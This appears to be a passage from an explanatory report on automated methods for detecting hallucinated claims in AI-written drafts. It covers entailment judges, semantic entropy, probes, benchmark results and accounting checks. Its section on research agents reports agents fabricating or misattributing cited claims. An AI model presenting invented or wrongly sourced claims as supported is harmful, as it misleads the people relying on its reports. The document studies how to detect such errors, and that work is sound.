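The judge can be a small model trained to detect *entailment*, which means that one text follows from another. Its training data consists of many pairs of texts, each labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given a passage and a claim, the model returns a probability for each label, and the program flags the claim if the probability that the passage implies it is too low. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly trains BERT, a small language model, to estimate the probability that an answer is a hallucination, given the question and the evidence. Such models are fast and need little compute, but they don't output explanations.

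The alternative is to instruct a large general model to check the claims. Masimov and colleagues told theirs to use only the supplied passages, choose one of three verdicts, name the most relevant passage and explain the choice in one short sentence. Some systems use both methods. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tries an entailment model first and passes only the doubtful claims to a large model.

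Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared a prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a smaller one, Mistral-7B, that they trained on labelled examples from each test. Both models judged whole answers against the source text, so we can learn little from the results about splitting answers into claims or searching for sources. One test, the researchers' own TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers by three AI models. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination. The source texts average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000.

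| Test | Errors | Claude recall | Claude precision | Mistral recall | Mistral precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Produced on request | 87% | 78% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 86% | 48% | 70% | 64% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 82% | 60% | 77% | 58% |

The trained model was almost perfect on HaluEval, where a model had been instructed to write wrong answers. On natural errors, it did no better overall than a general model with a carefully written prompt. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of deliberately wrong answers, which is little help in finding unintentional errors.

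Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures on TRIVIA+ imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the good answers. If only 5% of answers were bad, a check with the same recall and false-alarm rate would be correct in only about 13% of its flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

Every detector performed worse on long sources. Claude's F1 score fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the trained model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is only two or three printed pages, much shorter than most documents a consultant's report cites.

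People found the task hard too. A single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six opinions on each sentence. Many test sets avoid that work by using a language model to label which answers are correct. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the model's labels matched the careful human ones only 75% of the time. The model-made labels also inflated the scores of similar detectors. A version of the Claude judge with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 0.93 against the model-made labels and 0.69 against the human ones, presumably because both models made the same mistakes. Training on imperfect labels had a smaller effect, lowering the trained model's score from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64.

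### An audit of 606 flags on heart guidelines

These tests examine parts of the process, but Masimov and colleagues followed a complete system from first draft to corrected answer and checked by hand every claim the system flagged. They wrote 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, 100 about particular patients and 60 about facts such as treatment thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and judged each claim against the five most relevant passages of the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claims that the smaller model judged to be contradicted, in up to three rounds.

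The researchers compared four methods of retrieving passages. The first kept each table of recommendations whole. The second put each recommendation in its own passage, the third also limited the search to the right guideline, and the fourth limited it to the right section. They ran each method three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 checked answers. The first round of checks produced 606 flags.

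| Retrieval set-up | Flags | Real hallucinations | Precision | Distinct errors caught in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 of 59 |
| Single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 of 59 |
| The same, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 of 59 |
| The same, right section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 of 59 |

Only 284 of the 606 flags marked real hallucinations. In 235 cases the verifier wrongly flagged a claim that agreed with the guideline. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. It is debatable whether those 37 are false alarms, because a cardiologist would want to know about out-of-date advice, and the study counts such claims as errors when they remain in a final answer. Treating them as real catches would raise precision from 47% to 53%.

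Limiting the search to the right section gave the best results in both respects, but this was possible only because the researchers had written each question from a known section. Ordinary reports rarely identify the section that supports a claim, though a footnote with a page number would serve the same purpose.

On average, one run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the known errors, depending on the set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The known errors are the 59 distinct errors that at least one run flagged and a medical expert confirmed. This total leaves out errors that no run flagged, so the true recall is probably lower. Only about 12% of the errors that a set-up caught turned up in all three of its runs. The verifier may not be the only cause of this inconsistency, because the four set-ups shared an answer only within a run. If GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer for the next run and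 got the fact right, that would still count as a miss.

Repeating the check is still cheap, since each run cost less than two cents per answer and the entire project cost $51.82. But more runs also produce more false flags, and a reviewer's time costs far more than the computing.

### How 3% of accepted claims can be most of the errors

To look for errors the verifier had missed, the medical expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. This low error rate is compatible with a recall of around 40%.

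| | Hallucinations | Other claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 | 606 |
| Accepted | about 452 | about 13,822 | 14,274 |
| Total | about 736 | about 14,144 | 14,880 |

The check caught 284 of the 736 errors, a recall of 39%. The miss rate is about 3% because it divides the 452 missed errors by all 14,274 accepted claims, most of which were correct to begin with. About 5% of the claims were wrong before the check, so an accepted claim is only slightly more likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

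The estimate of 452 is rough because it is based on five wrong claims in a sample of 100. The researchers give a range of 95 to 963, which would put recall between 23% and 75%. The estimate also counts every occurrence of an error, while the 59 above are distinct errors, so the close match between 39% and the single-run figures is partly luck.

The false-alarm rate in the same table is 2.3%, far lower than Claude's on TRIVIA+. Precision was still below 50% because correct claims outnumbered wrong ones by about 19 to 1.

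The missed errors were small and specific. One answer defined a fast heart rhythm as at least 175 beats a minute, where the guideline says 170. Another raised a recommendation to the strongest class. Among the 59 known errors, 42% concerned numerical thresholds and 24% the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% attributed invented content to the guideline. The researchers think a program that compares numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the expert's five. ("Recalculating numbers and running code" covers checks of that kind.)

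They also had GPT-5.4 judge 906 claims again with the same passages: all 606 flagged ones and 300 that the verifier had accepted. The two models agreed on 74.2%. Chance alone would produce about 48% agreement on this sample, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.505

A kappa of 0.505 is moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Nearly all the disagreement was over flags. GPT-5.4 agreed with 96% of the acceptances but only 63% of the flags. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations but also repeated 113 of the 235 mistaken flags, so the stronger model shared about half of the weaker one's errors. Flagging only what both models reject would raise precision to 61% but lose about a sixth of the real hallucinations caught. The section "How automated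 checks and human review work together" covers such combinations.

A single doctor confirmed the errors and reviewed the accepted claims, and both models came from OpenAI. GPT-4.1-mini is far behind the best current models, so the method could achieve better rates with a stronger one. But firms choose small models for this job, as the researchers did, because the verifier reads every claim with its passages, which makes up most of the text a system has to process.

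### When software rewrites what it flags

After flagging a claim, the system in the cardiology study went straight to rewriting. This worked well by the system's own measure, as 85% to 95% of the rewriting loops ended with the verifier rejecting no claims. Of the 59 known errors, the system corrected 38 and turned eight into weaker statements that were easier to defend.

The final answers still contained 49 flagged claims that were actually wrong, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%). Much of this damage began when the verifier rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4, which had been told to fix whatever the verifier rejected, changed it. Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier wrongly rejected, 15 became errors, 17 lost some of their content, and 12 stayed the same.

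The study reports that 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error, and calls this a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude. Both figures are too favourable. The reduction is calculated by comparing 284 wrong claims at the start with 32 wrong answers at the end. The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, roughly a sixfold reduction. Both reported figures also leave out errors that the verifier had accepted. There would be about 452 of these, nearly one for every four answers, and the rewriting model had no instruction to change them.

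When a person will review the work anyway, these results favour flagging suspect claims over rewriting them automatically. A reviewer can dismiss a false flag after a minute of checking the source, but a false correction is harder to spot because it reads as smoothly as the rest of the text and has already passed the verifier.

### Unsupported claims in research agents' reports

Research agents cite many web pages in one report, so claim checks suit their work. Haque and colleagues had agents imitate the reports of a professional research firm. Each report contained about 19 to 27 checkable claims. GPT-5 extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each one with the page it cited. If the program couldn't read a page, GPT-4o searched the web for the source.

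Zhan and colleagues built a harder test, DeepHalluBench, from 100 questions, most of which they chose because other agents had hallucinated on them. A quarter of the questions have no correct answer. Their program checks the agents' visible working notes as well as the final reports. If the cited documents don't support a claim, it searches everything else the agent retrieved. The claim counts as misattributed if any of that material supports it, and as fabricated otherwise.

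| Agent | Financial reports: cited page does not support claim | Financial reports: could not be checked | DeepHalluBench: fabricated | DeepHalluBench: misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 17.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Perplexity | 18.5% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Grok | 34.1% | 12.7% | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Qwen | not tested | not tested | 11.5% | 11.4% |
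| Salesforce | not tested | not tested | 10.6% | 21.4% |

A misattributed claim is easier to fix than a fabricated one, since the right source is already among the documents the agent found. About two thirds of the Salesforce agent's unsupported claims had support in another document, so its total of unsupported claims is less serious than it looks. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, fabricated claims about twice as often as it misattributed them. Some errors also led to later ones. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that did so occurred in the first third of the work. A reviewer who finds an invented claim should therefore look for conclusions that depend on it.

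The results also depend on the assignment. When the agents imitated a second firm's reports, the share of Gemini's claims that the program couldn't check rose from 13% to 43%, because the agent cited pages that were generic, inaccessible or constantly changing. Gemini's rate of unsupported claims fell from 17% to 12%, and a reader who saw only that figure could mistake it for progress.

All these percentages are based on the verifier's flags, so they include its mistakes. DeepHalluBench's verifier was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a test based on Wikipedia, and on 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which uses scientific claims. Its 13% error rate on SciFact-Open is about as large as the fabrication rates in the table. The researchers had two people annotate 20 research runs, about 8,800 items in all, and used the results to improve the verifier. Even so, differences of two or three percentage points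 between agents mean little.

Haque and colleagues also checked reports by human analysts. The analysts gave few citations, so GPT-5.2 searched the web for evidence. It marked 4.7% of the claims in one firm's reports as errors. The researchers examined some of these and found that most came from rounding or conflicting sources. One analyst wrote that Johnson & Johnson had bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, but the price in the press release was $6.5 billion. The program flagged the claim because it allowed a difference of only 1%. In another case, an analyst put CVS's 2023 operating income at $14.6 billion, but the company reported $13.7 billion. That gap is too large for rounding, so a reviewer would have to find out whether the analyst had made a mistake or used a different definition of operating income.

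## Detecting errors when there is no source to compare

Many sentences in a draft have no footnote, and some sources are behind a paywall or in files the checker can't open. In these cases, a program can look for signs of error in how the model produced the text, or use another model to judge whether the text is right. Both methods are weaker than comparing a claim with its source, because a model can assign high confidence to a false claim. They can still help a reviewer choose which claims to look up first.

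There are four signals to work with:

| Signal | Access it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the generated words | The probabilities the model gave its words, which not every provider releases | Almost nothing, since the model calculates them as it writes |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | Only the text of the answers | Usually five to ten extra answers per question, plus comparing them |
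| Patterns in the model's internal activity | The numbers inside the model, so in practice an open model | Training on example answers, then very little |
| A second model's own knowledge | Only the text | One reading by the second model |

Most studies of these signals report AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly picked right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. It does not give the share of flags that will be right, which also depends on the score at which answers are flagged and how common wrong answers are.

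### Word probabilities and repeated answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Low probabilities can be a sign of guessing. The usual summary of these probabilities is *perplexity*, which is 2 if the model gave each token a probability of one half and rises as the probabilities fall. But a probability can also be low because there are several good ways to say the same thing. When asked for the French capital, a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", even though all three give the same answer.

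Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring disagreement in meaning. Their method asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The last step calculates the *semantic entropy*:

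H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights the answers by their probabilities and performs about as well.

One of the paper's examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that seven of ten answers say G12C, two say G12D and one names something else:

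H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30, and ten that agree would score 0. The score applies to the whole question, so a draft that gives the correct majority answer gets the same 0.80 as one that gives a wrong minority answer.

Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The grouping can be wrong, as in one case where it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and made a correct answer appear uncertain.

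Semantic entropy is one form of *self-consistency* check, which treats disagreement among repeated answers as a sign of error. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, tests whether new answers support or contradict the original one.

Long texts have to be checked claim by claim, because a second version of a report would cover different points in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then collected three new answers to each question. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But a report with 500 claims would need at least 1,500 extra answers, which the program would also have to compare. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

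The model that gives the new answers also needs the information used to write the draft. If the draft takes a sales figure from a client's private file and the program asks for the figure without providing that file, the answers will vary even though the figure is right.

### When every answer repeats the error

Suppose all ten answers name the same wrong target for sotorasib. They form one group, so *p* is 1. Because ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is also 0, which is the safest possible score.

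Common misconceptions are a typical case, because the model learned them from human-written text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The average was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to zero, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address errors of this kind. They designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and call these "confabulations". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead use that word for errors that persist however the question is reworded.

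Kim, Gal and colleagues asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, some other wording or setting produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the models had got wrong. On another 36%, the models stayed confidently wrong in every wording and setting. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell from 36% to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty at least once on most of those questions.

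Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors and 36% of the errors that rewording could fix. They gave their highest scores to questions where the models had admitted uncertainty on at least one version of the question. Inviting a model to say "I don't know" may therefore expose many of the errors that these detectors catch most easily.

Semantic entropy is also worse at detecting invented claims that immediately follow other invented claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long answers from four Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters. These later inventions had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the first in the run, and were nearly four times as common. A reviewer who finds one invented detail therefore has reason to keep checking the sentences after it, even if the detector rates them as safe.

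### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model writes, its layers of calculation produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany wrong answers. Training one usually requires answers that someone has labelled right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the need for labels by training the probe to predict semantic entropy. The probe can then estimate semantic entropy from one answer, where calculating it directly would take several.

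Probes can catch some of the errors that a model repeats. In *The Confidence Manifold*, they reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. Of the uncertainty-based detectors that Kim, Gal and colleagues tested, those that read internal states found persistent errors best.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared a detector that reads internal states with an outside model that judges the text. Across four groups of outputs sorted by length, the detector scored 0.96 to 0.98 and the outside model 0.89 to 0.97. On the longest tenth of outputs, their scores fell to 0.87 and 0.80, but that group contained only 31 outputs, too few to establish which was better.

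The main weakness of probes is that they do worse on unfamiliar material. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on one set of questions and found that it did worse on others, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples. A probe trained on trivia might do poorly on market forecasts. A firm that buys access to a commercial model usually can't use a probe because it can't access the hidden states.

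### Asking a second model

Anyone can ask another model to find errors in a draft. Without evidence to check against, that model can catch only errors that conflict with what it learned in training or with the rest of the text. It may also have learned the same false information as the first model.

HaluCheck tests how well models detect errors when they have no source to compare. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, had AI models plant errors in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions by swapping names, changing numbers or inventing details. One obvious error changes an Israeli music duo to a Norwegian one, while a subtle one changes a song's run from 29 weeks to 28. Half of the test items contained errors. The 14 models could answer that a passage contained an error, that it did not, or that they were uncertain, and "uncertain" counted as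 half right.

The table divides the scores of five models on English text into their parts, calculated from the published scores and rates of "uncertain".

| Model | Score | Right | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 76.6% | 16.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 81.1% | 0.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 67.9% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.5% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
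| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 37.5% | 55.6% | 6.9% |

The two Gemini models have similar scores, but Flash was wrong more than twice as often as 3.1 Pro because it almost never answered "uncertain". GPT-5 Mini was wrong about as rarely as Gemini 3.1 Pro but left more than half of the passages undecided. A person who checks every undecided passage would therefore have far more work with GPT-5 Mini than with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

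Results from another part of HaluCheck suggest that "uncertain" should be treated as a flag. That part consists of descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the customs of a made-up "Kingdom of Virell". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of the English descriptions and found an error in the other 7%, so it accepted none. GPT-5.4 didn't accept any either.

Locating an error was harder than noticing it. When the models had to quote the erroneous words, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 73% and GPT-5.4 had one of 43%. Mistakes in the first verdict carry over into these scores and account for some of the gap. When the models located the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected it 86% of the time and GPT-5.4 64% of the time.

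HaluCheck also includes records of AI agents at work. The researchers altered one step, for example by having the agent report ID 8 when the database had returned ID 5, and then adjusted the later steps to match. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the English records with 72.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 72.3%. On the Chinese records, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 64.6%, and most other models scored around 50%, no better than guessing. Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself, because when people inspected samples, about 8% of the planted errors in the English records and 16% in the Chinese ones were not valid.

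Even when GPT-5.4 rightly judged an English record faulty, it identified the first wrong step only 73% of the time. ("How people trace the reasoning behind a conclusion" describes how a person does this.)

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways to improve the results on smaller models:

- Letting five Qwen3 models reason before answering helped them find and correct errors in real passages. It also made them less likely to answer "uncertain" about invented things.
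- Web search generally helped more than reasoning, though stronger models gained little. With search, the task becomes a check against retrieved evidence, the subject of "Checking each claim against its source".
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, improved two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck. On tests from other sources they got better at Chinese text but worse at English text and agents' records.

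The fine-tuning result fits the earlier finding that a trained judge was nearly perfect on deliberately written errors and much weaker on natural ones. HaluCheck's errors are also planted, so the researchers compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on natural errors. For English text, models that were more accurate on planted errors also tended to be more accurate on natural ones (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). For agents' records, the correlation was only 0.17, so HaluCheck accuracy is a poor predictor of which model would be most accurate on agents' real mistakes.

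The test included no Claude models and nothing newer than GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which were not tested, may do better. The researchers also did not measure how well people do on the same task.

### Why detector scores can mislead

To score a detector, researchers must establish which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's, and counted any answer that scores below a cut-off as wrong. A long correct answer shares little of its wording with a two-word reference, so this method can count it as wrong. A detector that simply gives long answers high error scores then appears to work.

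In *The Illusion of Progress* (EMNLP 2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the ROUGE labels on answers from two small models with labels from GPT-4o mini. People checked 200 answers, many of them chosen because the two kinds of label conflicted, and agreed with the GPT-4o mini labels much more often than with the ROUGE labels.

Many detectors' scores fell under the new labels. The largest drop was for perplexity on one model's answers to Google search questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the new score; relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy fell less on the same answers, from 0.836 to 0.729.

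Answer length alone did almost as well as the complex methods, since wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral 7B, the average length of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.71 under the new labels, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for perplexity. Length is little help in checking a report, where a false claim may differ from a true one by a single digit.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for every detector. The table shows the AUROC of six of the detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA and CCS both use the model's hidden states.

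| Detector | Questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| CCS | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

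More access to the model did not guarantee better detection. SAPLMA and CCS both use the model's internal activity, but SAPLMA scored highest of the six detectors in every column, while CCS was close to guessing. SAPLMA had an advantage, because it was trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Perplexity scored higher than semantic entropy in four columns out of five, with a fraction of the computation. Summarization is probably the task closest to writing a consultant's report, and no detector scored above 0.70 on it with any of the four main models.

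Semantic entropy scored 0.63 on questions in Li and colleagues' study, but it averaged 0.76 on the same Llama model in Janiak and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues used more varied questions and five repeated answers instead of ten. They also left out refusals to answer, which Janiak and colleagues counted as errors. Uncertainty-based detectors tend to give high scores when a model admits uncertainty, so counting refusals as errors probably makes these detectors look better.

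Error-detection methods can give correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six methods on 600 answers from four very small models, and three tended to do this: semantic entropy, a second model acting as judge, and a check against retrieved evidence. According to Cherif, semantic entropy did so because the models repeated the same misconception when they were wrong but varied their answers more when they were right. The judge and the evidence check gave almost every answer the same score.

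Cherif reversed these three scores before comparing the methods. Semantic entropy then had an AUROC of 0.53 and the judge 0.51, so both were still close to guessing. The evidence check had 0.45, so it would have done slightly better over all 600 answers without the reversal. Having the model rate its own answer worked best, at 0.69, followed by self-consistency at 0.64.

Telling whether a score needs reversing, or choosing a cut-off, requires a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. In HalluScan, the models got 2.5% of the school science questions and 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong. Cut-offs chosen on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 score of 0.85 there but only 0.06 on the science questions. A firm using such a detector should set the cut-off on a sample of its own hand-checked work that contains enough errors to give a meaningful result. Self-consistency's best result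 in HalluScan, an AUROC of 0.93 on the science questions, is based on only five wrong answers.

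## Recalculating numbers and running code

If a figure in a draft was calculated from other figures, a program can check it by redoing the calculation. Suppose a writer reports that a company's revenue grew by 20%, from $40 million to $50 million, having mistakenly divided the increase by the new revenue. The program divides the increase by the starting revenue, (50 − 40) / 40, and gets 25%.

The same kind of program can re-add totals, recompute percentages and compare each figure in the text with the spreadsheet cell it came from. Units, periods and signs are harder to check because they are often given in a heading, away from the number. If a program copies "3,200" from a column but drops the heading "thousands of dollars", it will accept "$3,200" in the draft. It can also miss a quarter's sales reported as a year's, or a loss reported as a profit if the minus sign is dropped.

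Recalculation also needs some tolerance for rounding. Three shares of 33.3% add up to 99.9%, and a program that required exactly 100% would flag a correct table. But a program with any tolerance will miss errors smaller than that tolerance.

### Errors that break an identity and errors that don't

An accounting *identity* is an equation that must hold for every company. The best known is assets = liabilities + equity, where equity is what would be left for the owners after the company had paid its debts. In this invented balance sheet, each draft contains one mistake:

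| $ million | Correct | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 120 | 120 | **80** |
| Unpaid customer bills | 80 | 80 | **120** |
| Equipment | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total assets | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Liabilities | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Equity | 180 | **108** | 180 |
| Liabilities + equity | 500 | 428 | 500 |

In draft A, two digits of the equity figure are swapped. Liabilities and equity now add up to $72 million less than assets, so a program that checks whether the two sides are equal will flag the draft. In draft B, the figures for cash and unpaid customer bills are swapped. The totals are still correct, so the draft passes the same check, but the company appears to have a third less cash than it does. A program would have to compare each line with the original accounts to find this error. A balance sheet copied from the wrong year would also pass the check on totals.

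*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how well 14 language models and a program with fixed rules detect such errors. The test uses the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies. Panda made faulty copies by changing one number in each, usually by 0.5% to 20%, up or down at random. Some changes broke a sum within a statement. Others broke a link with the previous year's figures or a link between two statements, such as the rule that closing cash must match on the cash flow statement and the balance sheet. In a last group, the changes ranged from tiny to extreme.

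The models judged 105 sets of statements, 43 clean and 62 with an error:

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

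The seven models in the last row flagged every set of statements, so their flags contained no information. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real gaps between the numbers shown. The sums were right, so a calculator would not have helped. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that the statement gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out the other current assets. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because they listed simplified sums for the models to check.

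The fixed rules had the same difficulty when more were added. With 15 rules, the program caught 53% of the errors in the full collection of 1,942 faulty copies. It found every broken link between statements but only 14% of the inconsistencies with the previous year. With 30 rules it caught every error, but it also flagged every clean set, because some of the new rules treated an incomplete list of items as complete. The 15-rule program raised no false alarms partly because of how Panda prepared the data. Panda excluded companies whose original data did not add up and calculated some missing figures so that they fitted exactly, which made the data tidier than real accounts would be.

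Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also misleading. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted errors, Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79%, and it still raised no false alarms. But the test had only 43 clean sets, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. At that rate, if 5% of statements contained an error, about one flag in three would be right.

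When the fixed rules allowed almost no tolerance, the size of an error made little difference. The program caught every change to a figure covered by a rule, but no others. When Panda told it to ignore gaps of up to 5%, its recall fell from 53% to 22%. Sonnet 4 caught unrounded errors of every size, even those below 1%, but the stray decimals make this weak evidence.

Panda warns against reading the results as a ranking of models, because they come from one set of instructions and the models may have seen the real filings in training. Each faulty copy also contains a single random error, whereas someone falsifying accounts would adjust several figures so that they still agreed. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything, including correct accounts, even though they are newer than Sonnet 4 and come from the same company. A firm that relies on a model for this work should therefore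 test it again after every upgrade, including on accounts known to be correct.

### GRIM: whether an average is possible

Researchers who audit scientific papers often can't access the underlying data, so they test whether the published numbers could all be true. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a check for averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

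Suppose a paper reports that 25 people gave an average answer of 3.47.

1. Multiply the average by the number of people: 3.47 × 25 = 86.75.
2. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. The nearest candidates are 86 and 87.
3. Divide each by 25. The results are 3.44 and 3.48.

Twenty-five whole-number answers cannot average 3.47, so the average or the number of people is wrong, or some of the answers were not whole numbers.

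The test becomes weaker as the number of people grows, because more averages become possible. If a paper reports averages to two decimals, a group of 25 people can produce only about 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings, so a random typing error in the decimals has a 75% chance of producing an impossible average. That chance falls to 25% with 75 people and to zero with 100 or more. If each person's score is itself the average of three questions, 25 people count as 75.

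When percentages have one decimal place, the test works on larger samples, up to about 1,000 people, which makes it useful for the surveys often quoted in business reports. For instance, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible number. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and received data or an explanation for nine, all of which contained real reporting errors. In several, the average was right and the stated number of participants was wrong. One of the nine also included a false alarm, because they had mistaken an average over several questions for answers to a single one. The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate, since nobody checked the flags in the other articles, and researchers who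 knew their data had problems may have been less willing to share them. It also doesn't report what share of naturally occurring errors the check catches.

### Statcheck: whether a p-value fits

Many studies report a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Authors usually print it beside a test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from "no effect", and the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size. A program can recalculate the p-value from those two numbers.

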